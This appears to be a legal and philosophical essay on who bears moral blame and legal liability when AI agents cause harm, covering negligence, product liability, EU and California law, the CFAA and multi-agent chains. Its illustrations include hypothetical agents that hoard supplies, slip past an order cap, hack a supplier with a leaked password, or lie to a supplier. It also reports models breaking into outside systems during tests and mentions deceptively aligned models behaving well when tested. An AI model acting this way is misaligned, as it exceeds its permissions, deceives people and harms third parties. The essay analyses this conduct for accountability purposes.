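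According to Porter, people who put an AI system to work delegate to it in a similar way. The user hands over a task, the developer sets the system's goals and limits, and in some fields a regulator approves it. If the system causes harm, the harm is attributable to all of them as if they had acted in person, even if none of them foresaw it. This attribution only makes them open to moral judgement. They deserve blame if they were negligent, or if the purpose of using the system did not justify the risk. Porter also expects them to consider moral values, as well as likelihood and severity, when they assess the risk.

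This works well for a learned objective. The laboratory set up the training and the furniture maker chose to use the agent, so both have to answer for the useless boxes. Whether they deserve blame depends on what they considered beforehand. It seems harsh to hold the clerk responsible too, since she typed the task because her employer had told her to use the service. It makes more sense to hold the manager who adopted the service responsible.

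Delegation explains less when the harm comes from an interaction between agents. Suppose a human buyer had ordered early because prices were rising, and a human salesman had raised prices because orders were coming in quickly. They would have produced the same spiral, and perhaps neither would have been at fault. Treating the companies as if they had acted themselves therefore doesn't show that they did anything wrong. They would be to blame only if they let fast-reacting agents deal with each other without a good enough reason or suitable limits.

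### Whose attitude to risk

People's different positions can also lead them to disagree about which risks are justified. Thoma imagines an automated rescue centre that must send its only team to one of two accidents. The team will certainly save one person at the first, while at the second it has a 50% chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. Going to the second accident saves 1.5 people on average, but many human coordinators would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma thinks this is neither irrational nor immoral.

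A designer has to consider what happens when her program makes this choice repeatedly. Over 100 independent emergencies, always taking the certain option saves 100 people, while always gambling saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Playing safe therefore seems unreasonable from the designer's position.

Thoma describes artificial agents as moral proxies, which make choices on someone's behalf, and asks whose proxies they should be. The answer affects the common view that users and designers share responsibility. If the program takes the risky option and saves nobody, it seems unfair to blame a coordinator who would have saved the one person. If it takes the safe option, it seems unfair to blame the designer for the extra deaths that result over the years.

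Part of this conflict disappears if the designer is responsible for how the program handles risk, and the coordinator for using it when she knew how it did so. That requires the designer to tell her how it handles risk, or to let her choose the setting herself. Thoma mentions such adjustable settings, but points out that letting users choose more cautious ones would almost certainly lead to worse results overall.

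The designer's case for gambling also depends on the emergencies having independent outcomes. If a flaw shared by every copy of the program made all 100 gambles succeed or fail together, gambling would save either 300 people or nobody, with equal probability. The designer would then face the coordinator's choice at 100 times the scale, and playing safe would look reasonable again.

A learned objective raises a different problem, because the agent may not be a good proxy for anyone. When the purchasing agent bought boxes for chairs that no longer existed, it followed neither the furniture maker's attitude to risk nor the laboratory's.

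### Answering for harm without being at fault

Some harms will remain for which nobody deserves blame. Nyholm and Lang discuss healthcare AI whose workings people can't inspect. They propose that using such systems becomes permissible if those involved voluntarily take on some moral responsibility for things they are not strictly to blame for. A parent does something similar when she apologises for a window her child broke and pays for a new one.

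In the March case, the furniture maker's director could visit the bakery, explain what happened, offer some of the spare boxes and cap future orders. This would repair some of the harm to the bakery's owner without pretending that the director had done wrong, and it would help her more than a finding that somebody had imposed an unjustified risk.

The proposal's weakness is that taking responsibility is voluntary. A considerate furniture maker might bear the whole burden while a laboratory with far more money says nothing. If taking responsibility is what makes it acceptable to use the system, a company should say what it will answer for before it starts using the system, rather than decide after the harm.

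### Many hands and responsibility voids

In a large organisation, so many people may contribute to an outcome that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think AI makes it worse, because data pass through many organisations and each may add a small error. A person who receives a wrong decision may not know where to complain. The encyclopaedia article *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to assign responsibility.

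Better records can help with the problem of many hands, but not with a responsibility void, where a group causes a harm and no member is responsible for it even when all the facts are known. Suppose three managers had voted on the box order as the three agents did earlier, and each was wrong about a different condition for understandable reasons. The order would have gone out even though each of them would have refused it.

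Some apparent responsibility voids disappear once we consider earlier decisions. Somebody chose that voting procedure and could have added a final vote on the order itself. If the risk of such results was well known in the company, that person may be to blame. It is harder to blame someone in this way for the price spiral, because nobody arranged for the two agents to interact.

*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the usual concept of a responsibility gap is defective, for groups as well as for machines. It proposes replacing the concept with two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". An investigator who has failed to find out who was responsible should keep looking, but if she has found that nobody was responsible, further investigation won't produce anyone to blame.

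### Holding a group answerable

Another way to deal with a responsibility void is to hold the group itself responsible. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organisation can be an agent in its own right. Tomašev and colleagues apply this idea to groups of AI agents. They note that company law can hold a firm, rather than its individual employees, liable for harm as a single legal entity. They think similar legal and technical structures could make groups of AI agents answerable.

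Making a group pay is easier than showing that it deserves blame. To deserve blame, a group should at least be able to recognise that a choice matters morally and to control what its members do about it. A company can meet this standard to some extent, because it can hear the bakery's complaint, work out what went wrong and change its rules. The purchasing agent and the wholesaler's agent can't meet it as a pair, because they have no shared procedures or funds and nobody speaks for both.

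The proposal is easiest to apply when one company owns all the agents, but that company can already be held responsible for them. It could be more useful in an online marketplace where agents with many owners trade under one operator's rules. Tomašev and colleagues suggest, for example, that an agent should deposit a bond before taking on high-consequence tasks and forfeit it if an independent overseer finds malicious or negligent conduct. Even there, the group's responsibility should not excuse individuals, such as a manager who ignored a clear warning about the agents.

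### Could the agent be to blame?

Porter thinks today's systems can't be morally responsible. Engineers call a system autonomous when it works without direct human control, but that doesn't mean it can choose and reflect on its own aims. She argues, however, that future systems operating among people might learn to act out of genuine concern for others. They could then share a little of the responsibility, as a human delegate sometimes does. She calls this argument speculative.

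The case against holding an AI system itself morally responsible is that blame is addressed to someone who can understand it and respond, for instance by feeling regret or making amends. Developers can correct a model by retraining it, but this doesn't require the model to accept that it did wrong. *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2022) asks whether anger at an AI system could be fitting when anger at a broken-down car is not. A learned objective isn't enough to make anger fitting, since a wasp also has aims and nobody holds it morally responsible for a sting.

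People do blame companies, which can't feel regret either, but a company has members who can, and it has money to compensate its victims. An AI agent currently has neither. Blaming it could also give its human principals an excuse to be less careful. Under Porter's argument they would have no such excuse, because they would remain responsible alongside any future system that shared the blame.

### A clinic without antibiotics

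These views can lead to different verdicts on the same facts. Suppose several hundred hospitals use a purchasing service to order medicines. The laboratory that trained the service's model ran 200 simulated shortages and saw no hoarding. The model hoards in about one shortage in 500, so a test of this size would miss the fault 67% of the time. The laboratory warned its customers that models sometimes learn the wrong aims.

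During a shortage, one hospital's agent orders four months' supply of an antibiotic. The distributor's agent fills requests in the order they arrive and sends the hospital everything it has. A small clinic that doesn't use the service gets nothing for three days, and one of its patients loses a leg to an infection.

| Serious injuries a year from medicines running out | Before the service | With the service |
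|---|---|---|
| At hospitals that use it | 8 | 1 |
| At other hospitals and clinics | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 4 |

Before it launched the service, the software company estimated only the risk to its customers' patients. A cap on orders during shortages would have prevented the extra injury at other clinics at almost no cost. Pharmacists often ration medicines in a shortage, so someone who had considered those clinics would probably have thought of a cap.

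| View | Who deserves blame for the lost leg or the risk of it | Who should answer to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias | Nobody, since nobody could have predicted this order | Nobody, under existing rules |
| Counting total injuries | Nobody, since the total fell from ten to four | Nobody in particular |
| Simpson and Müller | Those who left out the cap, since it was a reasonable precaution | The same people |
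| Porter | The software company, and perhaps the hospital, for a risk that the purpose of the service did not require | Everyone who delegated to either agent |
| Nyholm and Lang | Perhaps nobody | Those involved, by choice |

The table applies each view to facts that its supporters did not discuss, and they might want to know more before accepting the verdicts it attributes to them. Porter's verdict seems the best supported. The software company didn't need to foresee this order to realise that hospitals compete for scarce medicines. It left other clinics' patients out of its assessment and exposed them to a risk it could easily have avoided. The fall in total injuries is a strong reason to keep the service, but it doesn't justify leaving out the cap. The laboratory has a better defence because it tested for hoarding and disclosed the general danger, though it could have run more simulations.

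Now suppose the company had considered the other clinics and imposed a cap, but the agent had got round it by ordering through three of the hospital's departments, a workaround no reasonable test would have revealed. There would then be little case for blaming the company. Porter would still attribute the harm to the people who delegated to the agents, and the patient could still expect them to explain what happened, pay for her care and close the loophole.

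## Legal liability for harm by one company's agent

The clinic's patient may want compensation as well as an explanation. A court can order a company to pay even if nobody there deserves moral blame, but what she must prove depends on the legal rule she sues under. The rules discussed here are mainly American and European. Suppose a clerk at the distributor filled the hospital's order by hand, so the hospital's agent was the only AI agent involved.

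### Negligence and foreseeable behaviour

In a negligence claim, the patient generally has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and thereby caused a legally recognised injury. *Panel* (Keith, 2026) reports these elements from a discussion in Washington in October 2026. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, told the audience that a claim would concern the company's conduct: "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company."

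The lost leg clearly counts as an injury. The bakery's lost trade might not, because courts are often unwilling to award damages for a purely financial loss to someone who had no dealings with the defendant.

The patient can base her claim against the software company on its failure to cap orders. A cap would have been cheap and would have worked whatever made the agent order too much, so she doesn't need to prove why it did. Her claim against the laboratory is harder because it depends on whether the laboratory should have discovered what its model had learned.

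A laboratory's liability for harm by its agent depends partly on what it had reason to expect. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?*, Jack Nelson, a security officer and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compares the problem to keeping a tiger in an unlocked cage, where the owner doesn't intend the tiger to hurt anyone but knows that it could. Since July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have each disclosed that their models broke into outside systems during tests. After these disclosures, a laboratory that tests a model's hacking skills on a poorly isolated network can hardly call a break-in unforeseeable.

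The disclosures are weaker evidence that the laboratory could have foreseen hoarding. Courts usually require that the defendant could have foreseen harm of the same general kind, not the exact way it happened, so foreseeability depends heavily on how lawyers describe that kind. "Agents get round restrictions to finish a task" would cover both a break-in and an agent that evades a cap by ordering through three hospital departments. It would not cover an agent that orders too much when there is no cap. An earlier complaint from any customer about hoarding would be much better evidence, because every copy of the model has the same learned objective, and a complaint from one hospital therefore gives the laboratory notice of the risk at the others.

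### How much testing is enough

American judges sometimes decide whether a precaution was reasonable with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a laboratory could spend $2 million on extra tests, and that without them a learned objective has a 1% chance of causing a $500 million loss. The expected loss is 0.01 × $500 million = $5 million, which is more than the tests would cost, so skipping them looks negligent.

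But this calculation holds only if the tests are certain to find the fault and the laboratory then corrects it. If the tests might miss the fault, their benefit is only the reduction in expected loss. In the earlier examples, forty runs have a 55% chance of revealing a fault that occurs in one run in 50, and 200 simulated shortages have a 33% chance of revealing hoarding that occurs in one shortage in 500. The table uses an assumed cost of $2 million for each set of tests.

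| Chance that the tests reveal the fault | Expected loss avoided | Worth $2 million? |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $5 million | Yes |
| 55% | $2.8 million | Yes |
| 33% | $1.7 million | No |

The formula also limits how much testing a court can demand. If the laboratory had already done the 40 runs and found nothing, another 40 at the same price would have reduced expected harm by only about $1.2 million, as estimated when it planned the whole programme.

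Disclosed incidents change the result by changing *P*. Before anyone had reported such behaviour, a careful laboratory might have put the chance at 0.1%. The expected loss would then be $500,000, and the tests would not be worth their cost. After several reports, 1% might be reasonable. The court should use the estimate that a careful company would have made before the harm occurred, and *L* should include losses to outsiders such as the clinic's patients. Nobody has good figures for how often training produces a dangerous objective, so each side can choose a value of *P* that suits its case. The formula is probably more useful for showing what the parties disagree about than for settling it.

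The patient must also show, normally on the balance of probabilities, that the missing tests would have prevented her injury. She can just about do so if the tests had a 55% chance of revealing the fault, but not if they had a 33% chance. A rare fault therefore helps the laboratory by making the tests both harder to justify and less likely to have worked.

### Whether an unintended objective is a defect

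Product liability can make a company pay even if it took reasonable care. In the United States, the patient would first have to persuade the court that the agent is a product. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) says that courts traditionally treated software as information or a service, but have begun to apply ideas from product design in recent AI cases. It cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a 2025 case about the death of a 14-year-old who had used a chatbot. The court let several claims proceed based on allegations about the chatbot's design and foreseeable harm, without deciding whether the allegations were true. A bill described in Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* would classify AI systems as products.

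If the agent is a product, the test for liability depends on the kind of defect it has. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, like a bottle that leaves the factory with a crack. The seller is liable for harm caused by the crack, however careful the seller was. A product has a design defect if the design itself is unreasonably dangerous, and in many states the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger.

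One can argue that a learned objective is a manufacturing defect. The laboratory intended a model that would order enough medicine, but training produced one that hoards it. Chance also affects training, so another run with the same data and settings might have produced a sound model. In that respect, the model is like a bad casting from a good mould. If courts accepted this argument, the laboratory would be liable even for a fault that no reasonable test could have revealed.

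The argument depends on whether "intended design" means the designers' wishes or their blueprint, a distinction drawn by Shah and colleagues. The model departed from the laboratory's wishes, but the laboratory may have followed its blueprint exactly, using the training data and reward it had planned. Designers rarely want their products to hurt people, so if wishes were the standard, almost every design defect would count as a manufacturing defect. Every copy of the model also behaves the same way, whereas a cracked bottle differs from the others on the shelf. A corrupted copy of the weights on one hospital's server would be a clearer case of a manufacturing defect.

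A design defect therefore seems the better description, so the patient has to propose an alternative design. She could suggest that the laboratory should have included more shortages in training and penalised hoarding during them. The CoinRun experiment gives this some support, because moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the wrong aim much less common. But she would need evidence that a similar change works for a large language model and doesn't make it worse at its job. If she succeeds, her evidence will be useful to anyone else harmed by a copy of the model, and the laboratory may have to correct or withdraw every copy.

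### The European directive

European law doesn't require a choice between these kinds of defect. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a product is defective if it does not provide the safety a person is entitled to expect or the law requires. Software counts as a product. The directive's preamble treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, as DataGuidance's *EU* notes.

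The directive entered into force in December 2024, but it covers only products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The original text read "after 9 December", and the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected this to 8 December so that a product first sold on 9 December is included. Each member state must put the rules into its own law.

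The patient could claim under the directive because it covers personal injury, but most of the other victims in these examples could not. Only natural persons can claim, and the directive excludes damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes and to data used professionally. It wouldn't cover the furniture maker's bill or compensate a company for an agent's intrusion into its servers. The bakery's owner couldn't claim either, because she lost trade but suffered no injury or property damage.

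To assess whether a product is defective, a court must consider, among other things, the effect of any ability to keep learning after release, and the foreseeable effect of other products used with it. The patient still has to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but the rules on evidence help her in several ways:

- If she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the laboratory to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test records. If the laboratory refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
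- If she proves a defect, and her injury is of a kind typically consistent with it, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided that she shows they are likely.

The laboratory can try to rebut each presumption. The third matters a great deal when the agent's objective is learned, because the patient should not have to find a search process inside the network. Evidence that the agent repeatedly hoards in simulated shortages may be enough.

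The laboratory also has a defence if the defect was undiscoverable given the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" at the time. The defence depends on whether anyone could have found the defect, not on what the laboratory knew or could reasonably have been expected to look for. The laboratory's 200 simulated shortages did not reveal the hoarding, but 1,500 would have had a 95% chance of doing so. On a natural reading, the defect was therefore discoverable, even if a court in a negligence case would excuse the laboratory for stopping at 200. The defence would be more plausible for a deceptively aligned model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test.

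A manufacturer can usually also escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product, unless the defect is due to software, including updates, that it still controls. A laboratory that introduces a learned objective through an update therefore can't escape liability by showing that the original model didn't have the defect.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability. It would have given victims access to evidence about high-risk systems to help them prove fault, and let courts presume that the fault caused what the system did. The Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Companies and others whose losses fall outside the product liability directive must therefore rely on contracts or national law.

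### Treating the agent like an employee

An employer is normally liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. If the same rule applied to AI agents, the patient could claim against the hospital without proving that anyone there had been careless.

Employers are usually not liable for harm an employee causes while doing something unrelated to work, such as when a delivery driver takes the van to visit a friend and hits a cyclist. A hospital could not convincingly claim this exception for an AI agent that had learned an objective of its own, because the agent was doing its assigned job of ordering medicine, though badly. The cyclist can also sue the driver, but nobody can sue the agent, because it isn't a legal person, and it has no money to pay damages.

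Another weakness of the comparison is that an employer's liability generally depends on the employee having committed a legal wrong, and a program can't owe or breach a duty. Gervais and Nay think courts can deal with this without making AI systems legal persons. In their view, the law uses intent to assign responsibility rather than to describe someone's mental state. Courts infer intent from conduct, and they attribute it to companies, which have no minds. American statutes on electronic contracts already let software form a contract that nobody reviewed at the time, because the decision to use the software counts as intent. Gervais and Nay would therefore let the law attribute an AI agent's conduct to a person or company without holding the agent itself responsible.

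They propose five factors for deciding when a court should treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. The law firm Jones Walker sets out the factors in a commentary on Mondaq, a legal news site, and cautions that they are not yet part of any recognised legal test. The investigator's results for the furniture maker's agent suggest how a court might apply the factors.

| Factor | What the court would consider | The purchasing agent |
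|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | The gap between what a person directed and what the system did | It ordered boxes for a dropped range in 34 of 40 runs |
| Goal persistence | Whether it kept pursuing an objective past obstacles | It filled the shelves by another route in 26 of 40 runs |
| Inducement of reliance | Whether its makers designed it to win trust or emotional engagement | An ordering service does little of this |
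| Opacity | Whether anyone can explain or reconstruct its behaviour | The tests revealed an aim but not the mechanism |
| Deployment context | Whether the setting is high-risk or the users vulnerable | A warehouse is low-risk, but a hospital would not be |

Suppose the agent falsely told a supplier that the furniture maker had a firm order for 2,000 chairs, to get boxes on credit, and nobody at the company knew about the message. The supplier would struggle to prove fraud if it had to find a person who knowingly lied. Under Gervais and Nay's approach, it could point to the agent's persistence in filling the shelves and ask the court to treat the false statement as the company's deliberate act.

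The factors have no stated weights, so two courts could apply them to the same agent and disagree. The last three also seem to concern danger more than intention. If nobody can explain why an agent acted, that is hardly a reason to think it acted on purpose, though it may be a good reason to make the company that chose an opaque system bear the loss. The proposal would be clearer if it separated reasons for finding intention from reasons for holding the company liable.

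### What California's AB 316 leaves open

Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill to prohibit such defences. The committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with one.

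California enacted the bill in October 2025 as section 1714.46 of its Civil Code. Under this section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*, 2026).

Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that courts might read this as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) records that an amendment of 2 September clarified which defences and evidence remain available. Under the final text, a defendant can still present any other affirmative defence, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability, and evidence of others' comparative fault. If the patient sued the laboratory in California, the law would affect the laboratory's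 arguments roughly as follows.

| The laboratory's argument | Effect of AB 316 |
|---|---|
| The model hoarded by itself, and we never told it to | Barred as a defence |
| No reasonable test would have revealed the hoarding | Allowed, as evidence about foreseeability |
| She would have lost the leg even with the antibiotic | Allowed, as evidence about causation |
| The hospital switched off the limit on orders | Allowed, as evidence about comparative fault |

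The patient still has to prove every part of her claim, and the law does not create strict liability. Evidence of a learned objective also remains relevant. The laboratory can't argue that it escapes liability because the model had an aim of its own, but it can argue that it had no reason to expect training to produce that aim. In a negligence case, the second argument may still allow it to escape liability. Courts will have to decide when an argument about foreseeability is really the prohibited defence reworded.

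AB 316 therefore probably changes fewer outcomes than it appears to. It prevents a company from using an agent's autonomy as a complete defence and shifts the dispute to what the company could have known and done. The two legislative analyses are not entirely consistent about its effect. Both say that nobody has successfully used the defence, but the later one also reports the Senate Appropriations Committee's warning that removing it may encourage lawsuits and make plaintiffs more likely to win.

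### Computer crime without a person who intended it

AB 316 covers "civil defendants", according to Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). Criminal charges raise a further problem because serious offences usually require a guilty state of mind. Gervais and Nay describe how the Model Penal Code, an influential American model law, ranks these states of mind from purpose through knowledge and recklessness to negligence.

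Suppose the furniture maker's agent can't use the ordering page, so it finds a leaked password and uses it to enter a supplier's computer system and reserve boxes. The main American law on hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits knowingly accessing a computer without authorisation. The agent entered the system without authorisation, but no person knew that it would.

Former prosecutors and officials disagree about how far the Act reaches. Kiran Raj, who worked at the Justice Department, told the Associated Press in the report carried by the Los Angeles Times that it would be hard to attribute an agent's intention to a company. Michael Zweiback, who formerly led a federal cybercrime section in Los Angeles, thought prosecutors had statutes they could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly. The Act does include an offence of recklessly causing damage, but it applies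 only if the offender intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation, so prosecutors would still need to identify somebody who intended the access.

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit considered who "accesses" a computer under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) when an AI agent does the work. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls it the first federal appeals court to address AI agents under the Act. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on a user's behalf. The assistant takes screenshots in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the browser. Yona's *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers* explains that a lower court had found that Perplexity probably broke the law, because it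 entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's.

The Ninth Circuit disagreed and lifted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity on 4 August. It held that, on the facts before it, the users had accessed Amazon's computers with the assistant's help. The court described the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. They expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims. On 18 August Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case.

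The ruling concerned an assistant that was doing what its users had asked, so it doesn't settle the case of the leaked password. If a court treated the purchasing agent as the clerk's tool, the clerk would have accessed the supplier's system, but not knowingly, since she had asked only for boxes. The laboratory and the software company might not have accessed it at all. The supplier could then have suffered an unauthorised intrusion without anyone having committed the offence. A manager who learned of the intrusion and let the agent carry on would be in a much weaker position.

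Liability may also depend on the software's design. Eric Goldman, who hosts the blog, notes in comments published with McCarthy's account that the opinion gives courts reason to look closely at what a provider does to help its users. At some point, which the court didn't define, the provider rather than the user would be accessing the computer. An agent that runs entirely on its provider's servers and chooses for itself which sites to enter seems closer to that point than an assistant in a user's browser.

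### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Two senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, want to change the state of mind required for liability. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October 2026 that they had introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, operators would be liable if they knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. Developers would be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop offences.

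In the case of the leaked password, prosecutors could show that the laboratory had reason to know the model could hack and that its safeguards were inadequate. They would no longer have to show that anyone at the laboratory wanted the agent to enter the supplier's system, and it would make no difference whether the intrusion came from a learned objective. The developers of most advanced models already know that their models can hack to some extent, so the outcome would depend almost entirely on what counts as a reasonable safeguard. This is close to the test for negligence, except that prison is a possible penalty.

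The standard for operators is less clear, at least in MeriTalk's summary. It could require the operator to be reckless, which is how Hawley described his plan in a newspaper article before the bill appeared. It could also require the agent to be reckless, in which case courts would need something like Gervais and Nay's factors to decide when software has taken an unjustified risk.

Many of the objections concern competition with China. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to keep up, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), an opinion piece in a conservative publication, predicts that heavy penalties would have a chilling effect. It also argues that the person who commits a crime should answer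 for it, and compares the bill to holding a carmaker liable when robbers use its car to get away.

The comparison with a robber works well when a user tells an agent to steal data, but not when the agent learned its objective in training, because then no user chose the crime. A closer comparison is a self-driving car that breaks through a supplier's gate because it learned in training to value short routes. The argument about competition is harder to dismiss, since liability does make development more expensive. But safeguards that cost less than the intrusions they prevent would still be worthwhile, and RedState gives no estimate of either cost.

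Some people want Congress to go further. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the hearing that the need to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws, and recommended strict liability for AI developers. A developer would pay for the harm its agents caused whether or not it had been careful. Courts would no longer have to decide whether the $2 million of tests was worthwhile, because the laboratory would bear the whole expected loss and could decide for itself. Courts would still have to decide which harms the agent had caused. A small developer might also go bankrupt before paying for a large harm.

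Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that the hearing ended without agreement on next steps. President Trump has repeatedly rejected more regulation of AI. According to RedState, the bill is unlikely to progress so late in the current Congress, which ends in January 2027. If it does not pass by then, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

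### Dogs, foxes and wolves

All these rules depend on the victim finding a company or person to hold liable. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, have proposed a scheme that draws on medieval English animal law and also covers agents nobody controls. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* explains that the scheme sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held accountable for them.

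A low-risk system with a clear owner is like a Pomeranian, and its owner pays for any harm. A high-risk system with an owner, such as one that ranks emergency patients, is like a pit bull and needs closer regulation. An openly available model that thousands of developers have copied and changed is like a fox, which people mostly tolerate. A high-risk system with no accountable owner is like a wolf, and the researchers recommend rules to keep such systems away from anything dangerous. Weinstock suggests digital "dog tags" that record an agent's owner, permissions and capabilities.

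Tags would make it easier to find an agent's owner, which is often the first thing a victim needs. But a developer can't record a learned objective it doesn't know about, so a purchasing agent might be tagged as low-risk until a shortage first leads it to cause harm.

Traditional common law on animals offers a partial answer. The keeper of a wild animal was liable for the harm it did even if he had been careful, while the owner of a dog was generally strictly liable only if he knew that it was dangerous. He often learned this from the dog's first bite. Copies of a model, unlike different dogs, share what they learned in training, so one serious incident could count as notice that every copy is dangerous, at least for a laboratory that had heard about it.

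By the researchers' own criteria, the agents in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face were closer to escaped pit bulls than to wolves, because they belonged to OpenAI, an identifiable company that can be sued. Harvard Magazine nevertheless gives the break-in as a version of the wolf scenario. If losing control of an agent were enough to make it a wolf, a company could weaken the case against itself by controlling its agents badly.

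Weinstock suggests making agents legally liable, as corporations are, when nobody can trace them to a person. An agent could pay compensation only if it had its own money, so he also proposes industry-funded insurance pools, government compensation funds and shared liability.

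## Dividing liability among several companies, and preparing for it in advance

The hospital's agent did its ordering alone. Liability is harder to settle when one company's agent passes part of a job to another company's agent and the harm comes from the combination of their actions.

Suppose a distributor stores vaccines for the company that makes them, and uses company X's logistics agent to ship them. X's agent finds company Y's freight agent in a public directory and sends it a request for transport at no more than 8 degrees. Y's agent hires a refrigerated container and calls company Z's agent, which controls the cooling. The limit is in Celsius, but Y's booking form has no field for the unit, and Z's agent works in Fahrenheit. Eight degrees Fahrenheit is about −13 °C, so the vaccines freeze, and the vaccine maker loses $10 million of stock.

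Each agent did what its company had designed it to do. Using a form instead of free text didn't help, because the same field meant different things at the two ends of the chain. Reid and colleagues call this semantic divergence, and suggest that companies agree on definitions before their agents deal with one another.

In a 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, Srinivasan argues that liability law assumes a single AI system with an identifiable developer and a person who authorised it to act. In a chain like this one, no person chose the combination of agents. She thinks this complicates the law on product components, the law on authority, and any attempt to prove joint wrongdoing.

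### Components that an agent chose

Under American product liability law, the maker of a component is generally liable if the component itself is defective. It can also be liable if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the finished product, and the integration made the product defective. Z is probably not liable on either ground, because its agent's documentation says that the agent uses Fahrenheit, and Z had nothing to do with the design of X's service. The vaccine maker would therefore seek damages from whoever assembled the product.

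Srinivasan points out that this doctrine assumes fixed components chosen in advance. X never specified Y's agent or Z's, because X's agent assembled the chain while running. A court would have to decide whether X counts as the assembler.

It could reasonably say yes. A restaurant whose chef buys from whichever boat comes in each morning is still responsible for the fish. X built an agent that looks for other agents and released it without limiting which ones it could use. Y is in a similar position because its agent chose Z's agent. The vaccine maker would still have to show what X should have done differently, such as accepting only freight agents that confirm the unit of temperature. That seems easier than deciding who the assembler was.

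### Who authorised the last agent

The comparison with an employer is weaker when the agents in a chain belong to different companies. A company that hires an independent contractor usually isn't liable for the contractor's wrongs, and Y's and Z's agents look more like X's contractors than its employees.

The law may not treat them as either. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's article for businesses, notes that under the leading American summary of agency law, a computer program is an instrument of the person using it. That works well for one agent with one user, but it is much less clear who was using Z's agent. Y's software called it, X's software started the job, and the job was done for the distributor, which had never heard of Z.

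Srinivasan adds that California's AB 316, which stops defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, does not specify which of several companies loses that defence. This criticism seems overstated, because the statute covers anyone who developed, modified or used the AI, which could include all three companies. The real gap is that each company can still offer evidence that the others were at fault.

In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) argues for a different rule, under which whoever accepts something from another agent is responsible for acting on it, because they could have refused it. Z would be responsible for accepting a bare number, and Y for accepting X's request and then Z's reply. The end user would have the final responsibility for using the chain at all.

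This is good advice for designers, because a cooling agent that rejected numbers without units would have saved the vaccines. It is less attractive as a rule for dividing losses, because it leaves the distributor with final responsibility for a chain it couldn't see and gives X less reason to check what its agent sends out. Burgess himself expects that tracing a harm will more often lead to a compromise among several agents than to a single culprit.

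It may be more useful to ask what each company permitted. X let its agent give work to strangers, and Y let its agent accept work from strangers and pass it on. Someone at each company decided to allow this, even though nobody planned this particular chain of delegation.

### Proving fault without records

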